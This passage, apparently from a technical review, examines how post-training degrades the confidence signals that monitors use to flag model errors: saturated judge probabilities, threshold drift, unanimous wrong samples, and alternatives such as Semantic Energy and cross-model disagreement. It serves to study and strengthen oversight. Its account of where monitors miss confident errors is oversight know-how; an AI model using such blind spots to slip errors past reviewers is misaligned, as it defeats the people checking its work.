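Outsiders can't repeat any of these comparisons on the leading commercial models of 2026, because the companies seldom release base versions. OpenAI's two charts from 2023 are still unusual in showing the same commercial model before and after post-training. The largest pairs of base and post-trained models in the studies above are open models such as Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters in total. In Tao and colleagues' before-and-after figures for ranking, the largest is the 30B Qwen3, which is small by current standards.

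Often the tuned model's token probabilities aren't available either. Tao and colleagues could not get usable probabilities from Anthropic's Claude models, OpenAI's reasoning models or DeepSeek's own service. They could for GPT-4.1, which answered 79% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.074 and an AUROC of 0.684. GPT-4.1 mini was slightly less accurate and had a worse ECE of 0.130, but its probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.727. An operator choosing between the two by ECE would therefore get the model whose scores are less useful for finding errors.

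The most recent commercial model in these studies is GPT-5.2, which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked whether proposed answers to MMLU questions were correct. Like the open models, it gave "true" a higher probability when the answer was presented as its own. The increase was 7.6 percentage points, and ECE rose by 0.077. Without a base version for comparison, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether post-training caused this. The researchers also didn't measure how well the probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones.

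## What happens to monitors that act on a probability threshold

A monitor with a probability threshold can take its score from the overseen model's log probabilities, as in the cascades described earlier. It can also take the score from a separate judge, a language model that reads the question and the finished answer and outputs a verdict. If the verdict must be "yes" or "no" on whether the answer is right, the score is the probability the judge assigns to "yes".

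A judge can catch errors that the overseen model made with full confidence. But the judge's own probabilities may be no more trustworthy than the overseen model's, because most judges are chat assistants that have been through the same kinds of post-training. Updating the overseen model immediately changes its log probabilities, which can affect a monitor that relies on them. A judge's scores change when the operator switches to a new judge, and they can also become less reliable when a new version of the overseen model makes mistakes that are harder to spot.

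### One threshold before and after tuning

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, both before and after tuning, and the operator sends every answer with a score below 0.8 to review. These numbers are invented:

| | Sent to review | Errors caught | Errors let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning, threshold 0.8 | 150 | 60 | 40 |
| After tuning, threshold 0.8 | 18 | 8 | 92 |
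| After tuning, threshold reset, ranking intact | 150 | 60 | 40 |
| After tuning, threshold reset, ranking lost | 150 | 15 | 85 |

After tuning, the error rate among the answers that nobody reads doubles from 4.7% to 9.4%. The reviewers might not notice the change in the second row, because their queue is shorter and 44% of the answers they check are wrong, up from 40%, so the monitor seems to have improved.

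The operator can raise the threshold until 150 answers go to review again. If tuning raised the scores without changing their order, these are the same 150 answers as before, with the same 60 errors. If the new scores are unrelated to correctness, the reviewers get 15 errors on average, as many as in a random draw. If the software reports the same score of exactly 1.000 for 900 of the answers, the operator can use the scores to select at most the other 100 and has to choose the rest at random.

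Variance, a content moderation company, reported a loss of this kind in *Alignment is not free* (2025), a post describing how a model upgrade removed the confidence signal the company relied on. The post suggests post-training as the cause, citing OpenAI's report that GPT-4 was less well calibrated after RLHF, but calls this explanation speculation and a hunch. An upgrade can change the base model and the training data as well as the post-training, so one company's experience can't identify the cause.

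### Judges that are almost always certain

Tian, Han and colleagues (*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2026) tested 14 models as judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs in which one answer is correct and the other is subtly wrong. GPT-4o's expected calibration error was 0.39 when confidence was measured by the model's own stated confidence, 0.47 by agreement among ten samples, and 0.45 by token probabilities. The two best-calibrated models, Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek-R1, still had errors of about 0.12 with stated confidence.

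Some of these figures probably overstate the problem. Mistral Nemo was right on only 20% of the pairs, when guessing would give 50%. The scoring may have counted a pair as right only if the judge chose the correct answer in both orders. If so, ECE compares the judge's confidence in one verdict with how often it gets both right. The test also included no base models, so it can't show how much of the overconfidence came from post-training.

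Token probabilities in particular tend towards the extremes. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes a test on 490 pairs of answers. The first answer was better in 31% of the pairs where the judge's token probabilities gave it, on average, a 3% chance of being better. Asking the judge to write down a probability reduced the average error from 0.27 to 0.12, but when the written probability was about 69%, the first answer was still better only 46% of the time.

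In the worst cases, the probabilities are almost all the same, so a threshold can hardly separate them. In *VERDI*, Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini check claims and summaries against source texts and return its verdicts in JSON. On three public datasets, at least 99.4% of the verdicts had a probability above 0.999. The probabilities didn't rank the verdicts usefully either. AUROC was 0.52 and 0.51 on two of the datasets and 0.37 on the third, where wrong verdicts tended to have slightly higher probabilities than correct ones. Three Qwen3.5 models had AUROCs between 0.32 and 0.49.

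The same GPT-4.1 mini did better on checks that Indeed, the job site where Qi and colleagues work, runs on its own generated text. On the three checks with about 50 or more wrong verdicts each, its token probabilities had AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.84. A judge's probabilities may therefore still be useful on one task even if they saturate on another.

Reasoning before the verdict narrows a judge model's probability distribution over scores without any retraining. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had judge models rate answers from 1 to 9 and measured the spread of each model's probability over the ratings. With the scale converted to 0 to 1, GPT-4o's average standard deviation was 0.103 when it gave a rating directly and 0.039 when it explained itself first. An operator who adds an explanation to the judge's prompt may therefore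 need a new threshold.

A judge's stated confidence can saturate too. *LiteSearch-VL* (Khaki, Safaei and Ginotra, 2026) used GPT-5 to grade answers to questions about images and asked it to rate its confidence as 0, 1 or 2. It gave a 2 in all 14,400 judgements. Most of these were easy comparisons of a short answer with a known one, for which the instructions called for a 2, so the judge may usually have been right. But it also gave a 2 in three judgements where its labels contradicted each other. A monitor that escalated judgements rated below 2 would have escalated none of them.

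### The information below the top score

An operator who keeps only the judge's most likely score discards any variation left in the judge's scores. Suppose a judge gives one answer an 8 with probability 0.6 and a 9 with probability 0.4, and gives another an 8 with probability 0.6 and a 6 with probability 0.4. The most likely score is 8 for both, but the mean scores are 8.4 and 7.2.

Wang, Zhang and Choi compared using a judge model's likeliest score with using its mean score, on pairs of answers for which people had chosen the better one. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 combinations of judge, prompt and dataset. When GPT-4o rated RewardBench answers one at a time without writing an explanation, the likeliest score was 84.0% accurate and the mean was 88.0% accurate. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 72.2% and 79.3%.

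Much of the gain came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of the RewardBench pairs, and Llama's tied on 35%. On those pairs, the mean picked the better answer 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama. All the judges in this study were tuned models, so post-training had left useful information in the less likely scores.

Leaving out the explanation usually helped too, and it helped the mean more than the most likely score. Some smaller judges were exceptions. When Prometheus 2, a 7-billion-parameter model built for judging, picked the better of two answers on one dataset, leaving out the explanation cut its accuracy with the mean from 75% to 33%.

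### Which models still return log probabilities

Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compiled a list of what the main commercial providers return:

| Model | Released | Log probabilities | Tokens listed per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | Yes | 20 |
| o1 | December 2024 | No | – |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | Yes | 20 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | – |
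| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | In some configurations | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | In some configurations | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | Yes | 20 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | November 2025 | No | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | No | – |
| Claude, all versions | – | No | – |

The list doesn't include the GPT-6 or Gemini 4 models. According to Qi and colleagues, GPT-5.4 provides probabilities only when the user switches reasoning off. An operator who wants to monitor that model's probabilities therefore has to give up the reasoning that makes it more accurate. The cut from 20 listed tokens to 5 matters less for a yes-or-no verdict than for a rating from 1 to 9, where the mean will leave out four of the nine possible scores. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can still read all of its probabilities.

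Monitors could use a model's stated confidence instead of its token probabilities. Hsiao compared GPT judges' scores for news summaries with experts' ratings and found that, on more subjective qualities, token probabilities worked better for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, while stated confidence worked better for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The test measured agreement with human taste, which isn't the same as detecting errors.

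It also took a prompt that warned the judge it had been overconfident in the past and made it argue for both verdicts before deciding. On a separate set of fact-checking tasks, this prompt lowered calibration error in all ten models tested. It reduced the accuracy of the older models by 1.8 percentage points on average but raised that of the newer ones by 0.7. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.4's calibration error was 12.7% and GPT-4o's was 8.0%, so a newer model's stated confidence isn't necessarily more accurate.

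Qi and colleagues' own method, which needs no probabilities, looks for signs of error in the judge's written analysis, such as steps that contradict the verdict or quotations that don't appear in the source, and combines them into a score. For GPT-5.4 mini on three of Indeed's checks, the 18% to 23% of verdicts sent to a person included 71% to 88% of the errors. The method can't detect errors whose reasoning is consistent throughout, which made up 59% of GPT-4.1 mini's errors on one public dataset.

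### Escalating when unsure

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of a threshold in use. JEV is a cheap commercial judge that returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no text. The system accepts JEV's most probable verdict if its probability reaches the threshold, and otherwise escalates the pair to GPT-6 Astra. With a threshold of 0.9, fixed in advance, the system escalated 31% of 1,610 new pairs, including 85% of those JEV got wrong. Its accuracy was 93.4%, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 Astra alone, and it cost 41% as much.

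JEV's confidence detected its errors better on some tasks than on others. AUROC was 0.88 on ordinary preferences between two answers, 0.83 on claims that came with evidence, 0.76 on pairs in which the wrong answer was written more elaborately than the right one, and 0.75 on JudgeBench. When JEV was checking for made-up claims in general responses with no reference text, its average confidence was 0.91 but AUROC was 0.50, so no threshold would have helped.

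The right threshold varied just as much. To stay within half a point of GPT-6's accuracy, the system had to escalate none of the preference pairs, 11% of the claims and 90% of the JudgeBench pairs. Temperature scaling didn't remove the need for separate thresholds. The fitted temperatures ranged from 0.65 to 4.45, and on new data they improved log loss for one task and worsened it for the other two.

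Li and colleagues also asked the conventional judges for probabilities. GPT-6's probabilities separated its errors from its correct answers well, with AUROCs between 0.83 and 0.91 on the three main tasks. But 41% of its errors on the preference pairs had a confidence of at least 0.9, compared with 21% of JEV's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figure was 53% on the preference pairs and 68% on JudgeBench, so a monitor that flags only answers below 0.9 would miss most of its errors on both. JEV's developer hasn't published how the model was trained, so it isn't known whether lighter post-training explains the difference.

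### When the score only measures difficulty

A signal can have a good AUROC and still detect errors no better than a simple rule. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) tested signals for deciding when a small model should hand a question to a larger one. On invented arithmetic problems, semantic entropy over ten samples detected the small model's errors with AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.87 in two runs. A rule that multiplied the number of digits by the number of operations did about as well, at 0.84 and 0.83, without running any model.

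On the grade-school maths problems of GSM8K, semantic entropy scored 0.87 at finding errors, while the number of steps in the published solution, a measure of difficulty, scored 0.65. The samples there contained information that difficulty alone didn't. The small model's token probabilities also scored 0.65, no better than counting steps. On the invented arithmetic they scored 0.43, slightly worse than chance, although they had scored 0.86 in a pilot with 15 questions.

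Pishehvar and colleagues recommend three more checks. One is whether the signal finds errors that the next stage can fix. On GSM8K, semantic entropy's AUROC fell from 0.87 for all of the small model's errors to 0.73 for those the large model would have corrected. Another check is how much a perfect signal could gain over sending everything to the large model. On the invented arithmetic, this was only 2.1 percentage points, too little to show whether any real signal is useful.

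The remaining check is cost. If the monitor draws $k$ samples from the small model for every question, escalates a share $r$ of them, and the large model costs $\gamma$ times as much per answer, escalation saves money only when

$$k+r\gamma<\gamma$$

When the small model writes ten samples per query, 56% of queries are escalated, and the large model is 12 times as expensive, the average query costs as much as 16.7 small-model answers. Sending every query straight to the large model would cost as much as 12. Token probabilities need only the one answer that the small model has already written, so the average falls to 7.7. Operators therefore keep using token probabilities even where sampling detects errors better.

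### What to measure again after a model change

Some checks don't require knowing the correct answers. Before switching, the operator can run the old and new models on the same recent questions and compare how many answers fall below the threshold, how many score above 0.999 and how many are tied. In the invented example, this would immediately reveal the drop from 150 flagged answers to 18. For a judge that compares two answers, the operator can also reverse their order. If the verdict changes, one of the two verdicts must be wrong, so the judge's confidence should have been low. In Li and colleagues' tests, 3 of JEV's 95 changed verdicts had a confidence of at least 0.9, compared with 52% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

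These checks can show that a score has changed, but not whether it still ranks answers correctly. To find that out, the operator needs labelled answers, including some that the monitor accepted, because most of the new errors in the example were among those. A small sample isn't enough to compare rankings. If 100 labelled answers include ten errors, an AUROC of 0.8 has a margin of error of about 0.17. With 1,000 answers and 100 errors, the margin is about 0.05. The operator should also test a simple baseline, such as question length, to see whether the monitor ranks answers any better.

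Setting a threshold takes fewer labels, provided the rule is cautious. In simulations with about 100 labels, Li and colleagues first chose the cheapest threshold that appeared to cost no more than two points of accuracy. On new data, the loss exceeded two points about 45% of the time. They then required that

$$\bar d-1.645\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt n}\ge-0.02$$

where $\bar d$ is the measured change in accuracy compared with sending everything to the stronger judge, $s_d$ is the standard deviation of that change across items, and $n$ is the number of labels. This cut the risk to about 5%. In a live test on two new sets of questions, with 100 labels for each, the rule chose strict thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99. The system matched GPT-6's accuracy, but it escalated 74% of the pairs and saved only a quarter of the cost.

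The same measurements are needed after changes that don't alter the weights, such as turning reasoning on or off, asking for a different output format or rewording the judge's prompt. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that even the position of the answer in the prompt matters, because tuned models gave higher scores to answers presented as their own. A judge also needs a new test when only the overseen model has changed. Its old error rate was measured on the old model's mistakes, and the new model may make more of the kind that fooled JEV, where the wrong answer is better written than the right one.

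## Whether repeated sampling still reveals doubt

If a model's token probabilities are saturated, or its provider doesn't return them, an operator can still ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers. This takes more computation but requires only the text of the answers. The method worked for the chat models that Farquhar and colleagues tested, and Nakkiran and colleagues found that agreement among a base model's samples is usually well calibrated. But it relies on samples differing when the model is wrong, and post-training may remove those differences.

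### When every sample agrees

When all ten samples have the same meaning, semantic entropy is 0 and self-consistency, the fraction of samples that give the most common answer, is 1, whether or not the answer is right. Each measure gives all such questions the same score, so its AUROC on them is exactly 0.5 for any model.

The damage to a whole set of questions depends on where the agreement occurs. Let $a$ be the share of right answers with unanimous samples, $b$ the share of wrong answers with unanimous samples, and $A$ the AUROC among the remaining answers. Then

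$$\mathrm{AUROC}=a(1-b)+\tfrac12ab+(1-a)(1-b)A$$

Suppose half of a model's answers are right, $A$ is 0.7, and the samples are unanimous on 40% of questions. If they are unanimous equally often for right and wrong answers, AUROC is 0.57. If they are unanimous for 70% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, AUROC is 0.85. The single-cluster rate is 40% in both cases, so to tell whether sampling still works, the overseer also needs to know how often the unanimous answers are wrong.

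Models can be wrong quite often even when all their sampled answers to a question agree. In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3 8B and Baidu's ERNIE 21B on TriviaQA and on a set of short factual questions in Chinese. Among the questions with unanimous samples, the error rate ranged from 14% for ERNIE on TriviaQA to 44% for Qwen on the Chinese set.

### Single-cluster rates before and after tuning

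The most detailed measurements of how tuning affects the single-cluster rate come from *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026), by an independent researcher. Liu drew ten answers to each of the 790 questions in TruthfulQA, at temperature 1 and with a limit of 40 tokens. Two answers went into the same group if they shared at least 40% of their pairs of adjacent characters. All ten answers formed one group on 40% of the questions.

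Changing the sampler's settings made little difference. Taking ten samples instead of three lowered the rate from 46% to 40%. In a smaller test with five samples on 50 questions, the rate was 42% at temperature 1 and 38% at 1.5. In another test, sampling only from the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability, as Farquhar and colleagues did, raised the rate by five percentage points.

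Liu then compared models on the first 200 questions:

| Model | Single-cluster rate | Average groups in ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| Qwen3 14B, tuned | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| Mistral 7B after SFT | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| Mistral 7B after SFT and DPO (Zephyr) | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after SFT (Tülu 3) | 0.0% | 9.02 |
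| Llama 3.1 8B after SFT, DPO and RLVR (Tülu 3) | 0.5% | 9.31 |

Two other tuned models, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral's own instruct version of its 7B model, had rates of 5.5% and 1.0%.

Liu concludes that DPO, not SFT, drives the collapse, but the evidence is thin. In the Zephyr lineage, the rates of 1.5% and 4.0% amount to three and eight questions, and the average number of groups fell by about the same amount at each stage. Qwen3 shows by far the largest effect, but its developers haven't released an SFT-only version, so outsiders can't tell which stage caused it.

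The Tülu 3 result is more informative because it shows that preference tuning doesn't necessarily make samples agree. Samples agreed completely on one question in 200, and the average number of clusters rose slightly after DPO and RLVR. An operator can check a particular model without an answer key by measuring how often all its samples for a question fall into one cluster.

### What counts as the same answer

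The base versions' samples formed more than nine groups out of a possible ten. A base model's answers about what happens to someone who swallows watermelon seeds are unlikely to have nine different meanings, so the character test must be counting differences in wording. Tuning also makes wording more uniform, so the rise from 1.0% to 28.5% reflects changes in both wording and meaning. Liu used the character test for all the comparisons between models.

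Other ways of grouping answers give very different rates. For all 790 questions, the rate rose from 40% to 79% when Liu compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each text's meaning. With entailment, the test that Farquhar and colleagues used, the rate on the first 200 questions was 6% to 9%, compared with 28.5% by character overlap. Liu argues that entailment is too strict for answers that reach the same conclusion with different details. That is plausible, but embeddings may also be too lenient, since two contradictory answers about watermelon seeds would be about mostly the same things.

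Two embedding models applied to the same 50 questions gave rates of 78% and 92%, but the models' counts of groups per question were almost uncorrelated (0.03). Liu treats the two rates as independent confirmation. However, an overseer needs to know which questions produced varied answers, and the two models hardly agreed on that.

The study's figures for longer answers appear to conflict. According to the abstract, when answers could run to 200 tokens, all the sampled answers still fell into a single group for 33.5% of questions, compared with 0% for the base model. A 50-question test gives 8%. Liu presents the 33.5% as a repeat of that test on more questions, but the 8% is for Qwen3 14B with answers grouped by character overlap, while the 33.5% is for Mistral 7B Instruct with answers grouped by embeddings. The base model's 0% also comes from character overlap, so only the 8% is comparable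 with it.

For Qwen3 14B, raising the limit from 40 tokens to 100 and then 200 lowered the rate from 32% to 10% and then 8%. Some of this fall occurs because the rate is based on wording, and longer texts share less of their wording even when they agree. Still, the headline figure of 40% applies to answers cut off after a sentence or two. For longer answers from this model, the best available figure is 8%, or four questions out of 50.

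The character test results also conflict between the main text and the appendix. The single-cluster rate rises from 28% to 55% in the main text as the matching threshold rises from 0.3 to 0.5, but falls from 59% to 29% in the appendix as the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.6. The rate can't rise with the threshold, because a stricter test can't merge more answers.

Liu compressed the models' weights to 4 bits so that they would run on a laptop-class computer, and this may have affected the results. On 30 questions at a threshold of 0.6, the single-cluster rate for Mistral 7B Instruct was 63% with 4-bit weights and 27% with 8-bit weights. Liu notes that the rates were equal at 0.7, but only two questions produced a single cluster in each version. The comparison between base and tuned Qwen3 is safer because both had the same compression, though the size of the effect in uncompressed models remains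 uncertain.

### Whether agreement explains the weak scores

On the 40% of questions where all sampled answers fell into a single group, semantic entropy was always zero, so its AUROC was necessarily 0.500. Average token entropy had an AUROC of 0.603 on the same questions. Liu argues that tuning removes variation between samples but can't fully suppress the uncertainty at each token, and calls the loss of variation an "alignment tax".

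Something other than unanimous samples must also have made semantic entropy weak in this test. On the other 60% of questions, the samples differed, but semantic entropy's AUROC was still only 0.572, close to token entropy's 0.587. With entailment grouping, its AUROC on the 200-question subset was about 0.51, although more than 90% of those questions had at least two groups.

The questions are one likely reason, because popular misconceptions can produce consistent wrong answers. Grading errors are another likely reason, because random errors pull every AUROC towards 0.5. The grader, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, agreed with labels based on the reference answers only 77% of the time.

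On more ordinary questions, sampling from recent tuned models still works moderately well. Ma, Pan and colleagues measured semantic entropy's AUROC at 0.70 and 0.72 with Qwen3 8B, and at 0.75 and 0.77 with ERNIE. Even on TruthfulQA, semantic entropy reached 0.639 in one of Liu's own tests, which used Mistral 7B Instruct and answers of up to 200 tokens. For a third of those questions, embeddings had put all the sampled answers in a single group.

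In the one lineage where Liu measured both, tuning reduced token entropy more than it reduced variety between samples. From base Mistral to Zephyr, entropy per token fell by 34%, from 1.175 to 0.776 nats, while average semantic entropy fell by 13%. Token entropy was also less predictive in larger models. With a simpler grading method, its AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.62 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, 0.54 for Qwen3 4B and 0.49 for Qwen3 14B.

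Token entropy did better on GSM8K, where Qwen3 14B solved 84.4% of 500 problems. The highest token entropy in each answer detected errors with an AUROC of 0.724, but answer length reached 0.849, and adding entropy to length improved this by only 0.002. Keeping the half of the answers with the lowest entropy raised accuracy to 93.2%, while selecting half by length raised it to 96.0%.

Liu argues that entropy works across tasks, whereas length is no use on TruthfulQA. But entropy added nothing statistically significant to length on 200 TruthfulQA questions. Liu also reports no sampling results for GSM8K, where Pishehvar and colleagues found that semantic entropy did far better than token probabilities.

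### Final answers after RLVR

Answers to maths problems are easy to compare, because two final answers are either the same number or not. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, drew 256 solutions per problem from two small Qwen models before and after RLVR, grouped them by final answer and computed the entropy. Entropy was lower after RLVR at every level of difficulty, including on problems that the base model had rarely or never solved, where the models mostly converged on wrong answers.

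The way RLVR learns can explain this. When it samples eight attempts per problem, a problem produces no update if all eight are wrong. A model that solves a problem one to four times in 256 attempts will fail all eight 88% to 97% of the time. Most updates therefore come from easier problems, and those updates can make right answers to hard problems even rarer. After training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model had no right answers on 17% of the test problems that the base model had solved one to four times in 256 attempts.

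The same model's accuracy rose from about 61% to 74%, and the most common of its 256 answers was right on 81% of problems, up from 72%. An overseer would have fewer errors to find, but the model's samples would disagree less on those that remained. Kim and colleagues didn't test whether entropy still distinguished right answers from wrong ones. It still could if it fell just as much on the problems the model solves. CSR, which rewards wrong samples for differing from one another, works directly against their convergence.

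Variation in a model's reasoning is a poor measure of variation in its answers. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) measured token entropy and answer entropy separately in models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with 32 solutions per question. According to Liu, it found that RLVR raised token entropy while lowering answer entropy. A model can reach the same wrong answer through many different lines of reasoning, and a monitor that averages entropy over the whole solution would then register high uncertainty unrelated to the answer.

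Agreement between samples may also arise before the model writes anything. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) gave base and tuned versions of a model eight open-ended requests, such as to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, and sampled 50 replies to each. For all eight requests, the tuned model's replies covered fewer topics than the base model's, and the most common topic made up a larger share of them.

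One experiment tested when the tuned model chose a food by supplying the opening words of some replies. When the reply began "Haggis is", the tuned model's entropy over the rest of the text was higher if the user had asked for any food than if the user had asked about haggis. The base model showed the opposite pattern. This suggests that the tuned model had already selected another food while processing the request, and that the supplied opening conflicted with that choice.

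If factual answers form in the same way, the random draw of tokens comes too late to change them, and rewording the question might reveal more than repeating it. This is an extrapolation, because none of the eight requests had a wrong answer, and naming the same favourite food every time isn't a sign of misplaced confidence.

### Samples that disagree while tokens look certain

Some small models seem to show the reverse of the pattern Liu describes. *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) tested models with 360 million to 1 billion parameters on five sets of questions. Average token entropy was below 0.01 bits in 32 of 35 combinations of model and question set, for right and wrong answers alike, but repeated samples often disagreed. In one example, Qwen2.5 0.5B answered "D" with a token entropy of zero, but five further samples gave D, A, B, D and C.

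These two observations are hard to reconcile. Mudgal writes that every token in such answers had a probability above 0.999. If so, the chance that three or more of five samples would give a different letter is about one in a hundred million. The entropy and the samples probably came from different prompts or settings. The pattern can occur when a model reasons first, as in Welch and colleagues' tests, but it shouldn't occur in short answers to the same prompt.

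Mudgal used semantic entropy to decide when to send a question to a larger model. Accuracy rose by up to 50 percentage points, but each test had only 20 to 50 questions, and the results were noisy. The same 360-million-parameter model, answering alone, scored 70% on a benchmark in one comparison and 40% on the same benchmark in another. The choice of larger model mattered more than the semantic entropy signal. With the same small model and the same rule for sending questions, the average gain was 26 points when the larger model was Phi-3.5-mini and 3 points when it came from the small model's own family.

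Gemma 3 1B was the exception. It gave consistent wrong answers, so its semantic entropy stayed near zero and the system never sent its questions on. Small models can evidently make unanimous errors too.

### Reading the logits directly

Ma, Pan and colleagues look for signs of doubt in the overall level of the logits, which is lost when they are converted to probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so two candidate tokens with logits of 20 and 10 have the same odds as two with logits of 12 and 2. Earlier work on image classifiers had found that logits tend to be higher for inputs that resemble the training data, so the overall level might indicate whether a question is familiar to the model.

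Their score, Semantic Energy, groups the samples by meaning as usual, then averages the negative logits of the tokens the model chose:

$$E(C_k)=-\frac1n\sum_{i\in C_k}\frac1{m_i}\sum_{t=1}^{m_i} z_{i,t}$$

Here $n$ is the number of samples, $m_i$ is the number of tokens in sample $i$, and $z_{i,t}$ is the logit of its $t$-th token. Lower energy means more confidence. When all the samples agree, the sum covers every sample, and the score can still differ from one question to the next:

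| Model and questions | Semantic entropy, all questions | Semantic Energy, all questions | Semantic Energy, unanimous samples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, Chinese set | 0.716 | 0.761 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3 8B, TriviaQA | 0.696 | 0.748 | 0.621 |
| ERNIE 21B, Chinese set | 0.774 | 0.802 | 0.589 |
| ERNIE 21B, TriviaQA | 0.751 | 0.810 | 0.658 |

All figures are AUROCs, and semantic entropy would score 0.500 in the last column. The improvement there is modest. For Qwen3 8B on TriviaQA, a quarter of the unanimous answers were wrong. If the scores of right and wrong answers followed normal distributions with equal variance, a reviewer who read the least confident fifth of these unanimous answers would catch about 30% of the errors, compared with 20% for a random fifth.

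The training loss does not depend on the overall level of the logits, so it does not make that level track the model's knowledge. Ma, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that logits behave like energies only because of how developers initialize and regularize their networks. Further training could change the level without changing any answers, so an operator would have to recheck the threshold after every update. The method also needs raw logits, because converting them to log probabilities removes the overall level.

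When all the sampled answers to a question fall into one semantic cluster, token entropy and Semantic Energy can still rank answers differently, because two questions can have identical token entropies but different logit levels. Liu is therefore mistaken in claiming that all logit-based scores give the same ranking in these cases, and that token entropy from a single answer would work as well as Semantic Energy. Nobody has compared the two scores on the same data. Ma, Pan and colleagues compared Semantic Energy only with semantic entropy.

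### From cheap signals to costly ones

Several weak signals may catch different errors, and a cascade can combine them without paying for all of them every time. It works like the cascades of models described earlier, but with a series of checks on one model's answer. If check $i$ costs $c_i$ and passes on a share $\beta_i$ of the questions it receives, the average cost is

$$c_1+\beta_1c_2+\beta_1\beta_2c_3+\dots$$

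In Liu's version, the first check is token entropy, which needs no extra computation. The second measures how close the question lies to other questions, on the theory that models are less reliable on isolated topics. The first check was enough for 57% of 401 TruthfulQA questions, so the second ran only on the rest. The cascade's AUROC was 0.538, compared with 0.532 for running both checks on every question, so skipping the second check didn't reduce accuracy. But both scores are barely above the 0.5 expected from chance. A version with a third check reached 0.601, while token entropy alone reached 0.586.

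The early exit is the more serious problem, because a cascade that accepts an answer when the first signal shows no doubt will accept every confident error, however good the later checks are. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier systems for consulting a second model only when the first model's samples disagreed. Their results suggest that the second model is most useful when the samples agree.

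### Disagreement between models

Hamidieh and colleagues replace some of a model's own samples with answers from other models. Let $\bar s_{\text{own}}$ be the average similarity in meaning between two of the model's own answers, and $\bar s_{\text{cross}}$ the average similarity between its answers and those of the others. Then

$$\text{total uncertainty}=1-\bar s_{\text{cross}}=(1-\bar s_{\text{own}})+(\bar s_{\text{own}}-\bar s_{\text{cross}})$$

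The first bracket measures disagreement among the model's own samples, and the second measures the extra disagreement between models. Suppose a model always dates a bridge to 1912, but three of four other models give a different year. If similarity is 1 for the same year and 0 otherwise, the first bracket is 0 and the second is 0.75, so the answer goes to a reviewer.

One study tested five tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from different developers, on ten tasks. It compared ten samples from one model with two from each of the five, so that the total number of samples was equal. Among the 5% of answers where the single model's samples disagreed least, disagreement between models was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. This difference faded as the single model's samples became more varied.

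Averaged over the five models, total uncertainty had a higher AUROC than sample disagreement on every task. The gain was 0.15 on HotpotQA and 0.13 on translation from German, but small on GSM8K and TruthfulQA. The benefit in selective prediction was smaller. When the system answered 80% of HotpotQA questions, accuracy rose from 66.2% to 69.2%. On TruthfulQA, accuracy fell from 75.0% to 73.0%, so this method doesn't solve the problem on the question set where Liu measured it.

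Results for commercial models were also mixed. On SimpleQA, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o, but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models are now several generations old, but newer ones may need outside checks just as much, since Claude Opus 4.6 often gave the same wrong answer across samples on the same questions.

In a variant that takes less compute, described in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), the second model reads the first model's answer instead of generating its own. The score is the second model's perplexity on that answer, which is the inverse of the average probability it gives to each token. This works best when the first model is confidently wrong and the second gives the specific wrong words a low probability. An open-weight model can supply these probabilities, so the overseer doesn't need them from the model under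 supervision.

Tuned models assign higher perplexity to other models' writing than to their own. Asvin G. and Lindsey measured this difference in every pairing of five large tuned models, and it grew with model size. Some of the disagreement that raw perplexity appears to show is therefore only unfamiliar style, and a threshold chosen for one pair of models may not suit another.

Questions with many good answers cause a similar problem. Two good summaries of one article can differ widely, and in Hamidieh and colleagues' tests, disagreement between models was least informative on summaries. The method also misses any error that the models share. Most developers train on much of the same web text, and some train on answers written by other companies' models, so all five models can repeat the same popular misconception.

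## Whether tuned models abstain when they should

In selective prediction, the operator's software, rather than the model, withholds low-confidence answers. A model can also decline by itself, by writing "I don't know", pointing out a false assumption or asking for a missing detail. Narrowing directly damages selective prediction, which relies on variation in the confidence scores. Whether a model declines by itself depends on what its training rewarded, so this behavior can improve while the scores get worse, or the reverse.

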